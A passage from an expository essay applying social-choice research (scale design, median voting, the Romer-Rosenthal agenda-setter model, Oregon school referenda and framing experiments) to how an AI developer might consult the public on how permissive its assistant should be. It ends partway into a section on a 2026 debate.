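Two scales can cover the same range and still produce different answers. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, in *Rating Scales*, asked a representative sample of German adults how successful they had been in life, on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The points were numbered from 0 to 10 for some respondents and from −5 to 5 for others. On the 0 to 10 scale, 34 per cent chose the midpoint or lower, compared with 13 per cent on the −5 to 5 scale. Follow-up experiments suggested that this was because people took "not at all successful" to mean a lack of success when it was next to 0, and actual failure when it was next to −5.

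"Cautious" can also be read in two ways. It might mean an assistant that volunteers little if the endpoint is numbered 0, but one that gets in the user's way if it is numbered −5. OpenAI partly avoided this problem on its −10 to 10 scale by stating that a negative score meant "avoid this".

The range can also change what people think the question is about. Schwarz and Hippler describe a study in which people reported how often they felt "really annoyed". Those who saw a list of low frequencies later gave more extreme examples of annoyance, apparently because they inferred that the researcher meant something rare. A convener who asks about "risky questions" could have the same problem. If the permissive end reads "explains how to make a nerve agent", principals will picture a different kind of question than if it reads "states the maximum dose of a painkiller", and their marks will not be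 comparable.

FORRT, whose online atlas tracks replications, lists a failed attempt in 2021 to reproduce a 2013 result on how familiar labels affect answers. But a convener can write better labels without settling that question. Schwarz and Hippler report that scales with a verbal label at every point seem more reliable than those with labels only at the ends. Describing an actual answer at each point would also leave principals less to guess about what the numbers mean.

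### Spacing and fixed votes

Now suppose the convener keeps the range but stretches its upper half, so that each step above 5 counts as two. The favourite points move from 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 to 2, 4, 5, 9 and 13. Their average is 6.6, or 5.8 on the original scale, so the assistant becomes more permissive than it was under the original average of 5.4. The median is still the principal's 5, which stands for the same behaviour as before. Any stretching that preserves the order of the points leaves the median's behaviour unchanged, because the median depends only on the order.

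Spacing matters again when the scale offers only a few options. Suppose each principal picks the option closest to her favourite point. If the options are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the principals choose 2, 3, 3, 10 and 10, and the median is 3. If the options are 0, 7, 8, 9 and 10, they choose 0, 7, 7, 7 and 9, and the median is 7. Both lists run from 0 to 10 and leave a gap around 5.

The five responses in *Let Them Down Easy!* run from two kinds of refusal, through redirection, to partial and full compliance. A convener could merge the two refusals and split full compliance into an outline answer and a step-by-step answer. The list would still have five options running from refusal to full compliance, but the middle one would be partial compliance instead of redirection. If people are drawn to the middle, that change alone would favour a more permissive assistant.

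Fixed votes can bring back the influence of the endpoints. Moulin showed in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980) that a designer can add these votes, called phantom voters, and keep the rule strategyproof. Jennings and colleagues examine a rule that spreads them evenly along the scale, which for five principals on a scale from 0 to 10 means 2, 4, 6 and 8. The rule is attractive because it can reflect the principals' numbers proportionally. If three vote for 10 and two for 0, the result is 6, whereas the plain median would be 10. With favourite points at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the rule gives 5, the same as the plain median. But if the convener extends the scale to 20, the fixed votes move to 4, 8, 12 and 16, and the result rises to 7, although no principal has changed her vote.

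### What endpoints can do under a median

With a plain median and a finely graded scale, the choice of endpoints has less influence than the choice of axis, because a new axis can put a different principal in the middle. New endpoints change what the middle principal gets but not who she is, as long as everyone reads the numbers as behaviours or everyone answers by position. If she reads the numbers as behaviours, the convener can keep her from getting 5 only by leaving it off the scale.

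If everyone answers by position, the convener can give her 3 without excluding anything. In that case her answer was a mistake that worked against her, because writing 5 would have raised the result to 4.2. Better labels and sample answers could correct that mistake, but they would not help a principal whose main concern is missing from the axis. They would also be less help to someone who, like Simonson's students, may have had no firm preference until she saw the options.

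The convener can test how much the endpoints matter by randomly giving half the participants a scale from 0 to 10 and the other half a scale from 0 to 6, with each number describing the same behaviour on both scales. If both halves have a median of 5, shortening the scale has not changed the result. If the second half has a median of 4.4 or 3 instead, the convener has measured the effect of their own choice of endpoints, and would have to explain why the assistant should follow the result from one scale rather than the other.

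## Choosing the status quo

Instead of collecting marks, a developer may draft a new rule for its assistant and ask the principals to approve or refuse it. Even if the axis and endpoints are fair, the result then depends heavily on the status quo, the fallback that applies if they refuse. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) shows how the fallback affects the result.

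### One proposal, take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal studied local public spending. An agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and residents vote yes or no. If at least half vote yes, the budget passes. Otherwise the district gets a fallback budget, which might be zero or last year's amount. The setter knows what the voters want, makes one proposal, and wants to spend as much as possible. Romer and Rosenthal did not assume bad motives, since a superintendent may sincerely believe the schools need more than most residents would choose to give them.

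The usual argument that majority voting leads to the median voter's favourite relies on competition. If one candidate offers a budget far from the median, a rival can win by offering something closer. The superintendent has no rival, so the median voter can only choose between the proposal and the fallback, even if she would prefer a different budget to both.

Suppose the five principals have favourite points at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the developer's favourite is 9, and the fallback is 2. Each principal minds an assistant that is one point too permissive as much as one that is one point too cautious. The principal at 5 is three points from the fallback, so she will accept anything up to 8, which is also three points away, if we assume as Romer and Rosenthal do that an indifferent voter says yes. The principals at 7 and 9 also prefer 8 to 2. The developer therefore proposes 8 and wins by three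 votes to two, whereas a proposal of 9 would lose.

Write m for the median principal's favourite, s for the setter's and q for the fallback. With symmetric preferences, q below m and s above it,

result = min(s, 2m − q)

The point 2m − q is as far from the median m as the fallback q is, but on the opposite side. A principal prefers a proposal to a lower fallback when her favourite lies above the midpoint between the two, so a majority accepts whenever the median principal does. If the fallback already lies between m and s, no proposal the developer prefers to it can pass, so the developer keeps the fallback.

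| Fallback | Highest point a majority accepts | Result when the developer wants 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |

When the fallback is below the median principal's favourite outcome, a worse fallback gives the developer a better result, because the principals will accept more to avoid it. The median principal gets her favourite only if it was already the fallback.

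Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that voters can be better off when the setter may impose some taxes without asking them, because that raises the fallback. If the developer could move the assistant from 0 to 4 on its own authority and needed approval only to go further, the vote would end at 6, instead of the 9 it would reach if every move needed approval.

For the same reason, they doubted a reform that Congress was then considering, which would have made federal programmes periodically justify their spending from zero. They argued that if a majority was unwilling to lose a programme, a fallback of zero could help its agency get a larger budget. A consultation has the same weakness if it starts with the assistant refusing every risky question until the public agrees otherwise.

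### When the median principal does not decide

The formula depends on symmetric preferences. Suppose the fallback is still 2, but the principal at 4 hates unnecessary refusals and minds one step too little permissiveness three times as much as one step too much. The fallback is two steps below her favourite point, which is as bad for her as six steps above it, so she would accept anything on the scale above 2. The developer can then propose 9 and win with the votes of the principals at 4, 7 and 9. The median principal votes no and loses, although nobody's favourite point has changed.

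Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this point with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge and needs two of three voters to approve its spending plan. If the voters refuse, they keep the old bridge, which does not correspond to any level of spending on a new one. Each voter has a spending limit above which she would rather keep the old bridge, and the department requests the most that two of the three will accept. As the old bridge gets better, the limits fall at different rates, and the voter whose limit determines the request changes four times. When the old bridge is very bad, the voters approve a sum so high that all three would prefer to spend less.

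A developer's fallback can also lie off the scale. For example, the developer might say that it will withdraw the assistant from schools or hospitals if its proposal is rejected. If most principals think this is worse than any point from 0 to 10, any proposal will pass, whatever the distribution of their favourite points.

Romer and Rosenthal do credit controlled agendas with one advantage, that of always producing a decision. Open competition between proposals can cycle when the fallback lies outside the spending scale, even though every voter's preferences over spending have a single peak.

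### A developer that also sets the fallback

In the 1978 model, the setter takes the fallback as given, because the law usually fixes it. An AI developer, however, may both write the proposal and decide what follows a refusal. With m = 5 and s = 9, it can then obtain its favourite outcome by announcing any fallback of 1 or less, since 2 × 5 − 1 = 9. Romer and Rosenthal do not state this result, which is inferred from their model, but they did remark that an agency controlled by people who want high spending may well prefer a low fallback.

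To do this, the developer needs to know only that the median is at least 4.5, because a fallback of 0 then gives the developer 9. By contrast, a convener who steers the result by choosing the axis has to know roughly where each principal stands on several matters.

The developer could get the same result by making 9 the fallback, for example by keeping existing rules that it wrote to suit itself. But then it couldn't claim a mandate, because the principals would have approved nothing. With a fallback of 0, it can report that a majority voted for 9. The low fallback also looks responsible, since refusing every risky question sounds like the safest choice when there is no agreement. A developer that wanted a very cautious assistant would have to threaten the opposite, that the assistant would answer nearly everything unless the principals approved restrictions. It would have trouble presenting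 that as prudent.

A threat only works if people believe it. Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process, and that any prediction requires assumptions about what the participants know and whether they look ahead. In a school district, the threat takes effect by law, whether or not the superintendent wants it to. A developer that refused every risky question would annoy its customers, so the principals might expect it to give way within a month. If they expect it to settle at 4, they will compare the proposal with 4 and accept nothing above 6. Principals who can switch to a competitor's assistant also have a fallback that the developer does not control, but people affected only by others' use of the assistant do not.

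### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing the model in Oregon. School districts there could levy a certain amount without a vote, which the state based on each district's spending in 1916, plus 6 per cent a year. Anything more needed approval in a referendum, so this amount was the fallback if voters said no. Half a century later, the rule gave some districts a substantial fallback and many others none, for reasons that had little to do with what current residents wanted. The setter model predicts that districts with a low fallback spend more, whereas the fallback should make no difference if voters got the median budget.

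Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, examined 111 districts that voted on budgets for 1971–72, allowing for income, the local cost of taxes and the number of children per family. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student in fallback funding to keep its schools open if no budget passed. Districts just below that threshold proposed 14.3 per cent more than districts just above it, and the average proposal was $957 per student. Some Oregon districts had in fact closed their schools for months after losing votes.

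Above the threshold, the results fit the formula less well. The simple model predicts that proposals should fall as the fallback rises, but they rose by nearly 0.2 per cent for each additional 1 per cent. This may be because setters don't know who will turn out to vote. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) had extended the model to uncertain turnout, and in that version proposals can either rise or fall with the fallback. Oregon is therefore good evidence that a disastrous fallback strengthens the setter, but not that making a tolerable fallback slightly worse does so.

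Voters also misjudged the fallback. Districts received state aid averaging $229 per student, which they would have kept even if voters had refused, but people voted as if it did not exist. If voters had known about the aid, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. In many places, superintendents benefited from a threat of closure that was partly imaginary. People vote according to the fallback they believe in, so a convener who describes it vaguely, or lets principals imagine something worse than the truth, can have the same influence as one who makes it worse.

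The well-informed agenda setters of the 1978 model would never lose a vote, but 42 of the 111 districts failed to pass a budget on the first attempt. Of these, 25 passed one on the second attempt, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth. On the second attempt, 16 superintendents made exactly the same proposal, 3 asked for slightly more, and only 10 cut it by more than 2 per cent. Ladha and colleagues suggest that turnout rose among people who feared a closure, and that some opponents changed their minds as it drew nearer. A developer whose proposal fails might also benefit from waiting and asking again.

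From 1987 to 1990, Oregon had a later "safety net" law that set the fallback at no less than a district's previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited the setters' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This evidence is more persuasive than a comparison of different districts in a single year, because the state changed the rule for districts that already existed. It also suggests an easy way to protect principals, who would be much harder to threaten if a refusal left them with last year's assistant.

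The setter seems to have more power in larger districts. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992), a study of 544 New York school districts, found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while proposals in small ones were closer to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* reached a similar conclusion about Oregon, where large districts used low fallbacks and implied threats of closure between 1981 and 1986 to obtain more than voters wanted. If small districts are more restrained because residents know the people who write the budget, a worldwide consultation by an AI company would be more like a large district.

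### Setters in the laboratory

Experiments have given the model less support. Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, gave one person a monopoly on proposals to test whether that person could impose their preferred option. According to Palfrey's survey of the field, *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy* (2005), the setter made a single proposal, which the committee accepted or rejected by majority vote. The model predicts that the setter will push the majority to the point of indifference. Instead, setters left the others some benefit, whether they chose from a list of options or picked a point on a line. Eavey and Miller concluded that an agenda monopoly lets the setter bargain with a voting body but not dictate to it.

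In a related experiment that Palfrey describes, the same researchers gave three-person committees a choice between the outcome that theory predicted and a fairer one. Eight of ten committees chose the fairer one. Palfrey compares the setter results with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. In theory the proposer should offer almost nothing, but the most common offer is half, and proposers keep about 60 per cent on average.

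Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, measured a weaker form of control. Committees of five MBA students each chose a point on a plane, and the result earned them credit towards a course grade. If they failed to agree, they got a distant point that was bad for everyone. Seven committees used ordinary majority rule and ended on average 2.2 units from the majority's point, the one that defeats all others. In eight more, only one member, the gatekeeper, could put amendments forward, and the gatekeeper's favourite point was about 131 units from the majority's. These committees ended on average about 50 units from the majority's point, towards the gatekeeper's favourite, though one chose the majority's point exactly. In five committees with a different gatekeeper, whose favourite was 47 units from the majority's point, the average shift was about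 10 units.

These gatekeepers could block any motion they disliked, but a majority decided when to end discussion and vote, so the others could hold out. The theory predicted only that results would fall along the line between the majority's point and the gatekeeper's favourite, and most fell close to that line. A developer that negotiates with a panel until both agree would be in a similar position. It would have considerable influence, but much less than the formula gives a setter who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

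Setters may take less than they could because they are generous or because they fear losing the vote. Students who share a room with their committee may feel awkward about taking everything, but a developer that polls thousands of strangers probably won't. Fear of a refusal would restrain the developer too, at least if it also dislikes the fallback. In later bargaining experiments that Palfrey reviews, proposers did better than everyone else, but by less than theory predicts when others could block a deal. So a developer with a fallback of 0 might propose 7 or 8 instead of 9, which would still be well above the median.

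A setter can also influence a vote without any threat. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, began with their own flying club, which had to choose a fleet of aircraft at one meeting, by majority vote, from a few hundred remaining possibilities. The two had strong preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. Members voted between sets of options, not between complete fleets. Later experiments indicated that the club's decision had not been an accident. Plott and Levine claimed only that control of the agenda alone could decide the outcome "within a range of circumstances" whose limits they did not yet know. A convener who asks first whether the assistant should answer risky questions at all, and only then how, groups the options in much the same way.

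### Proposing again after each vote

The superintendents who tried again mostly made the same proposal again. The setter that Ali and colleagues study instead adapts each proposal to the result of the last vote. A small example shows how she can succeed even when voters look ahead.

Suppose a developer has four possible versions of its assistant and ranks them W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst. Z is the fallback, and there is time for three proposals. The principals rank the versions as follows.

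| Principal | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

All three prefer Z to W, but two of the three prefer Y to Z, two prefer X to Y, and two prefer W to X. In the last round, the developer will propose its favourite among the versions that can defeat the current one: Y if the current version is Z, X if it is Y, and W if it is X. So with two rounds left, a group that starts from Y will end at W, and one that starts from Z will end at X.

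The principals can work this out too. When the developer proposes Y in the first round, they know that accepting it leads to W and refusing it leads to X. Principals 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they vote for Y. X defeats Y in the next round, W defeats X in the last, and everyone ends up with a version they like less than Z, the one they started with. If all three could bind themselves to refuse everything, they would keep Z. But in the last round, two of them would gain by breaking that agreement and accepting Y.

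Ali and colleagues call a problem manipulable if, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. They prove that with enough rounds before a deadline, the setter gets her favourite from every starting point if and only if the problem is manipulable. If the list of options is finite and no one's ranking has ties, one round fewer than the number of options is enough.

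The geometry explains why nearly every problem with three dimensions is manipulable. At any package other than her favourite, the setter hardly minds small changes that move neither towards her favourite nor away from it, and in three dimensions these changes form a plane. A majority almost always prefers some small step on that plane, for the same reason that no package defeated every other when A, B and C argued about detail and warnings. The setter offers that step, tilted very slightly towards her favourite, and the same majority still accepts. She gets her way even if the voters' favourites lie close together and far from hers.

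With two dimensions, the result fails if the setter's favourite lies outside the area that the voters' favourites enclose. If a developer wanted full detail and no warnings, its favourite, (10, 0), would lie outside the triangle formed by A, B and C. The developer could overcome this problem by adding a third issue to the package, such as how long it stores people's risky questions. Ali and colleagues show that this can help a setter even if the current policy on that issue is the one she wants.

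Benefits that the setter can transfer between voters have a similar effect. If a developer could attach usage allowances to its proposals and divide the allowances among user groups as it liked, the problem would become manipulable under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto. Three rounds would be enough under a simple majority or two-thirds rule, and five under an 80 per cent rule.

Dahm and Glazer (2012), in *How An Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose*, argue that Romer and Rosenthal's model understates the setter's power because it leaves out punishment. In their example, a setter in office for two periods faces 100 legislators. In the first period, he asks them to pay $10,000 each and keeps the whole million. In the second, he will again collect $10,000 from each but pay $10,001 to 51 of them, excluding anyone who voted against him the first time. A legislator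 who expects the first proposal to pass anyway gains nothing by opposing it and would lose the chance to be among the 51, so they all vote for it.

This method works only if the setter can withhold rewards from opponents. An assistant that behaves the same way towards everyone provides no such rewards, but a developer that regularly consults the same panel of business customers could offer lower prices or early access only to its supporters.

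Deadlines also affect the setter's power. Ali and colleagues point to earlier models with no final round, in which the setter is severely limited because the question can always be reopened. Their setter prefers a moderate number of rounds to either a single round or an endless process, so she has a reason to invent a deadline, and a product's release date could serve as one.

### Many proposals on one axis

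On a single axis, the problem isn't manipulable unless the setter and the median principal share a favourite, and a developer gains nothing from extra rounds. With the five principals and a developer that wants 9, no majority will move the assistant up from any point between 5 and 9. From a fallback of 2, the developer can reach 8 with its first successful proposal and can never get further. The principals gain nothing by refusing early, because the developer can make the same offer in the last round, so ten rounds produce the same outcome as one.

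This restraint is much weaker if the developer also picks the axis. Suppose the fallback is the assistant's present behaviour, (5, 5), which means moderate detail and moderate warnings. A, B and C have the same ideal points as before, (2, 8), (5, 1) and (9, 6), and the developer wants (10, 0). If the vote is about detail alone, with warnings fixed at 5, the median principal is B, who already has the amount of detail she wants. No increase can pass, however often the developer proposes one. If the vote is instead on an axis from "caution" to "freedom", the median principal is C, whose peak is 0.65 of the way along. The fallback is at 0.5, and C likes 0.8 exactly as much, so the developer's first proposal can move the assistant to (8, 2) with the votes of B and C.

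Both axes pass through the assistant's present behaviour, and a convener could defend either. Limiting the developer to one axis and one proposal would not prevent this result if the developer could pick the axis after learning roughly where the principals stood. To protect the principals, someone else would have to choose the axis and the fallback, or the developer would have to commit to both before it knew whom they favoured.

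## Issue framing and the introduction of new dimensions

A developer that has committed to an axis and a fallback still has to explain the question to the principals, and the explanation can change their answers or introduce a new issue into the vote. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, noted that researchers still had no agreed definition of a framing effect. A single dispute, such as whether an assistant should tell anyone who asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous, makes it easy to distinguish three things that people often confuse.

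### Three ways to change the answer

The convener could say that the assistant "answers 90 of every 100 questions about overdoses" or that it "refuses 10 of every 100", and both would describe the same policy. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 1981) showed that this kind of rewording can greatly change what people choose. People were asked to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. A second group was told that 400 people would die for certain under one programme and that the other had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22 per cent of them chose the certain option, although the programmes were the same.

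Instead of changing the options, the convener could stress one side of the dispute. The question might open with a parent whose child has just swallowed some pills, or with a teenager in distress who is looking for a lethal dose. Both situations occur and are relevant. This is issue framing, which leads people to give some considerations more weight than others.

William Riker described a third method, which he called heresthetic, in *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986). Suppose the five principals, with favourite points at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, vote between the assistant's present behaviour at 5 and a more permissive version at 8. The present behaviour wins by three votes to two. The developer currently stores every question about overdoses, so the supporters of 8 add a promise to delete them. The principal at 4 has always disliked the storage, and minds it as much as a move of four steps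 away from her favourite point. Since 8 is only three steps further from that point than 5 is, she changes sides and the new package wins, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

The losers could reply by offering 5 with deletion, which beats 8 with deletion by three votes to two. That result may not be final, because votes on two-dimensional packages can cycle, as they did for A, B and C.

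A simple formula, common in research on framing, separates the three methods. A person's attitude to an option is a weighted sum:

attitude = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is her evaluation of the option on one consideration, such as access to health information, and each w is the weight she gives that consideration. Ordinary persuasion changes an evaluation, for example by presenting evidence that publishing dose limits prevents overdoses. Issue framing changes the weights, and heresthetic changes the options themselves. The principal at 4 always gave weight to storage, but it didn't affect her vote because both original options included it. Rewording an option changes nothing in the formula, so Tversky and Kahneman's result is very hard to reconcile with the view that people choose this way.

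### A favourite point that depends on the question

The principal at 5 would put the assistant at 8 if she considered only access to information, and at 2 if she considered only preventing self-harm. If her dissatisfaction on each issue grows with the square of the assistant's distance from her ideal, her preferred position overall is the weighted average of 8 and 2, which is 5 when the weights are equal. A frame that raises the weight on access to 0.7 and lowers the weight on preventing self-harm to 0.3 moves her preferred position to 6.2, and a frame that reverses those weights moves it to 3.8. Under either frame, she still thinks 8 is best for access and 2 is best for preventing self-harm.

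The next table gives each principal two such answers and applies the same frames to all five.

| Principal | Best for access | Best for preventing harm | Equal weights | Access frame | Harm frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Median | | | 5 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

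A frame moves each principal by the change in weight multiplied by the gap between the answers her two considerations give. Principals 1 and 5 hardly move, because both considerations give them nearly the same answer. Principals 2 and 3 move furthest, because their two answers are far apart. In a dispute like this one, people may be near the middle of the scale because the two considerations pull them in opposite directions, in which case the median depends on the people whom a frame affects most.

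The median does not protect against framing, because a frame moves all the marks in the same direction. Preferences remain single-peaked under either frame, so the rule is still strategyproof, but this guarantees only that a principal does best by reporting the favourite point she has when she answers. She might have had a different favourite before she read the question, or if the convener had introduced the subject differently.

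*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, gives some reason to doubt that she would. Zaller argued that most people hold many partly conflicting considerations and answer survey questions from whichever happen to come to mind. On this account, the principal has real opinions about access and self-harm but no settled view of how to weigh one against the other, so her mark records a judgement she made on the spot.

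That need not be a bad judgement. Druckman observes that many scholars treat framing effects as evidence that citizens are incompetent. The charge is plausible when people reverse their choice because "saved" has become "die", but less so when someone worries more about self-harm after reading about a teenager in distress, since she may be taking seriously something she had overlooked. Still, neither introduction gives the convener the correct weights. Leaving out the introduction doesn't either, because people will then weigh the matter in light of whatever they last read about it.

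### What the experiments found

In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) tested whether frames change how much weight people give to different considerations. They showed participants one of two local news stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, the American white supremacist group. One story framed the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. People who saw the free-speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan, and a second experiment using a simulated electronic news service produced the same result.

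The researchers also examined whether a story makes an idea come to mind more easily or makes people think it matters more. They found that the stories changed how important participants considered public order, while free speech and public order came to mind about as readily in both groups. If that holds for AI, a convener can't neutralise a slanted introduction by listing every relevant consideration beside the scale, because the principals may already have them all in mind and still weigh them in line with the introduction.

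Each participant in these experiments saw only one story, but people in a public dispute usually hear from both sides. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), Druckman tested how exposure to both sides changes the effect, using problems like Tversky and Kahneman's. The wording influenced participants' choices when they saw only one version. This influence largely vanished when they also saw the other version or discussed the problem with people who had read it. Discussion among people who had all read the same version reduced the effect less.

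Issue frames are harder to cancel out. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Dennis Chong and Druckman (2007) tested which frames people found strong, then gave adults and students different combinations of frames about urban growth and a rally by an extremist group. A frame's strength mattered more than how often participants saw it, and competition between frames changed their effects without eliminating them. When two strong frames opposed each other, opinions tended to fall between the positions each would have produced alone.

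The difference between the two results makes sense. Someone who sees that "200 saved" and "400 die" are the same outcome learns that the wording gave her no reason to choose, whereas hearing about both the parent and the teenager gives her two good reasons that she still has to weigh. Hearing both does seem to help her weigh them. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) found that people who met both sides' frames were more likely to choose the position that matched their general principles. So a convener who presents both sides has probably reduced the problem. But if the story about the teenager is much better written than the one about the parent, Chong and Druckman's results suggest that it will still move the marks.

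In *Real, but Limited* (2022), a meta-analysis of 138 experiments on political framing, Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, small ones when frames competed, and negligible effects on behaviour. Psychologists conventionally call half a standard deviation a medium effect. The gap of 2.4 points between the two frames in the table is about one standard deviation of the principals' marks, roughly twice what a convener should expect from a typical one-sided frame. Framing can still affect the outcome of a consultation despite its negligible effects on behaviour, because the consultation collects attitudes and the developer then acts on them.

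Some critics had argued that talk of AI catastrophe distracts the public from immediate problems such as biased systems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim with framing experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed 10,800 participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate social harms, or as beneficial. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they saw, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

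This is a useful correction to the table, in which a gain for one consideration is always a loss for the other. People can come to care more about one risk without caring less about another. However, Hoes and Gilardi asked about each concern separately. If a convener made the same people place themselves on a line from "prevent catastrophe" to "fix present harms", those who became more worried about catastrophe would have to move away from "fix present harms". The result would look like the distraction that Hoes and Gilardi did not find in their experiments.

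### Lincoln's question at Freeport

One of Riker's best-known cases is the Illinois Senate election of 1858, in which Abraham Lincoln challenged the Democrat Stephen Douglas. Douglas depended on both Northern and Southern Democrats, and held them together with the doctrine that settlers in each western territory should decide for themselves about slavery. The Supreme Court had made this doctrine difficult to maintain in 1857 by ruling that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. At a debate in Freeport, Lincoln asked Douglas whether settlers could still lawfully exclude slavery before their territory became a state. Douglas would probably lose Illinois if he said no, and would offend the South if he said yes.

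Douglas said yes, because settlers could refuse to pass the local laws that slavery needed. He kept his Senate seat. Two years later the Democratic Party split between North and South, and Lincoln won the presidency with about 40 per cent of the popular vote. In Riker's reading, Lincoln did this without having to change anyone's opinion of slavery. He made Douglas take a public position on a question that divided Douglas's supporters, so Douglas would lose in the long run whichever answer he gave.

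The historian Don Fehrenbacher had already cast doubt on this story in *Prelude to Greatness* (1962). Douglas had given the same answer before Freeport, and told the audience there that Lincoln had heard it "a hundred times from every stump in Illinois". Southern leaders had also turned against Douglas months earlier, when he opposed a proslavery constitution for Kansas. Fehrenbacher was sceptical of the legend that Lincoln knowingly gave up the Senate to win the presidency. If he was right, Lincoln's question didn't put slavery in the territories on the agenda, though the issue did split the Democrats.

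Gerry Mackie went further in *Democracy Defended* (2003). He worked through Riker's published examples of cycles and manipulation, including his account of slavery and the election of 1860, and argued that Riker had wrongly reconstructed the preferences of voters or legislators in nearly all of them. The dispute is hard to settle because heresthetic requires fixed tastes, and historians seldom have a record of what people wanted both before and after somebody introduced a new question. A party may split because an old disagreement has come to a vote, or because people have changed their minds.

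AI developers can collect the evidence that Riker lacked. They can ask the principals to rate detail, warnings and storage separately, before anyone proposes a package and again after the vote. If the result changes but the ratings don't, that would indicate that the package caused the change. A change in the weights the principals give these issues would suggest framing instead. Both could happen at once, because someone who proposes deleting stored questions will probably also talk about privacy.

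### A chart in place of a line

Public arguments about AI are often between people who expect it to remake society and people who want to protect society from disruption. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) replace this single dimension with a two-axis chart. The vertical axis measures how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis measures how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation and the pace at which organisations change.

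They call the top-left corner technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks, and say many AI chief executives express it. They put their own new research organisation, STABL, at the top right, with those who take both AI and the bottlenecks seriously. The bottom-right corner, opposite technological determinism, is for people who treat existing institutions and professions as fixed and think technology must adapt to them.

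The geometry supports their complaint about the usual debate. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 10 and a convener asks people to place themselves on a straight line from the determinists' corner to the opposite one. The midpoint is the point on that line nearest the top-right corner. It is also the point nearest the bottom-left corner, where people think that AI is overrated and that institutions will hardly slow it down. People in both corners would mark the midpoint, and the convener would probably call them moderates.

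Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show what a one-dimensional framing leaves out. Determinists expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and their opponents reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept that reply but treat it as the start of the analysis, since one can then ask how to make drug testing faster and more efficient. Improving drug testing is a different proposal from waiting for superintelligence or defending the present system, and it doesn't lie halfway between them.

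The chart also puts together people who would be at opposite ends of an axis from "speed up" to "slow down". Some of the industry's strongest critics share the determinists' corner with its chief executives because both groups expect AI capabilities to decide what happens to society. These critics therefore concentrate on slowing those capabilities down. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), writing that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as akin to a separate species.

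Introducing a second axis helps the people who introduce it. On a single axis, STABL's position looks like a compromise. On the two-axis chart, it has its own corner, described there as sparsely occupied, and the chart was published to announce the organisation's launch. This is close to what Riker meant by heresthetic, though the second axis may also be a real improvement.

The chart's labels also frame the issue. Few people would say that they fail to take something seriously, so the top-right corner sounds wise before anyone has argued for it. A determinist could object that she has thought hard about clinical trials and concluded that AI will find ways to shorten them. Someone who defends professional licensing might fully accept AI's potential and think that potential is why licensing matters. Both could say that the chart presents a disagreement about facts or values as a lack of attention.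 The chart also has no axis for who should own or control powerful AI, a question that could divide people in every corner.

### Governing society and completing a task

The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI was partly about whether it involved one question or two. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had laid the groundwork in an October lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he urged his audience to reject a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force behind society. He said people shared this expectation because they thought it inevitable, not because they agreed it was good. When he published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he noted that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

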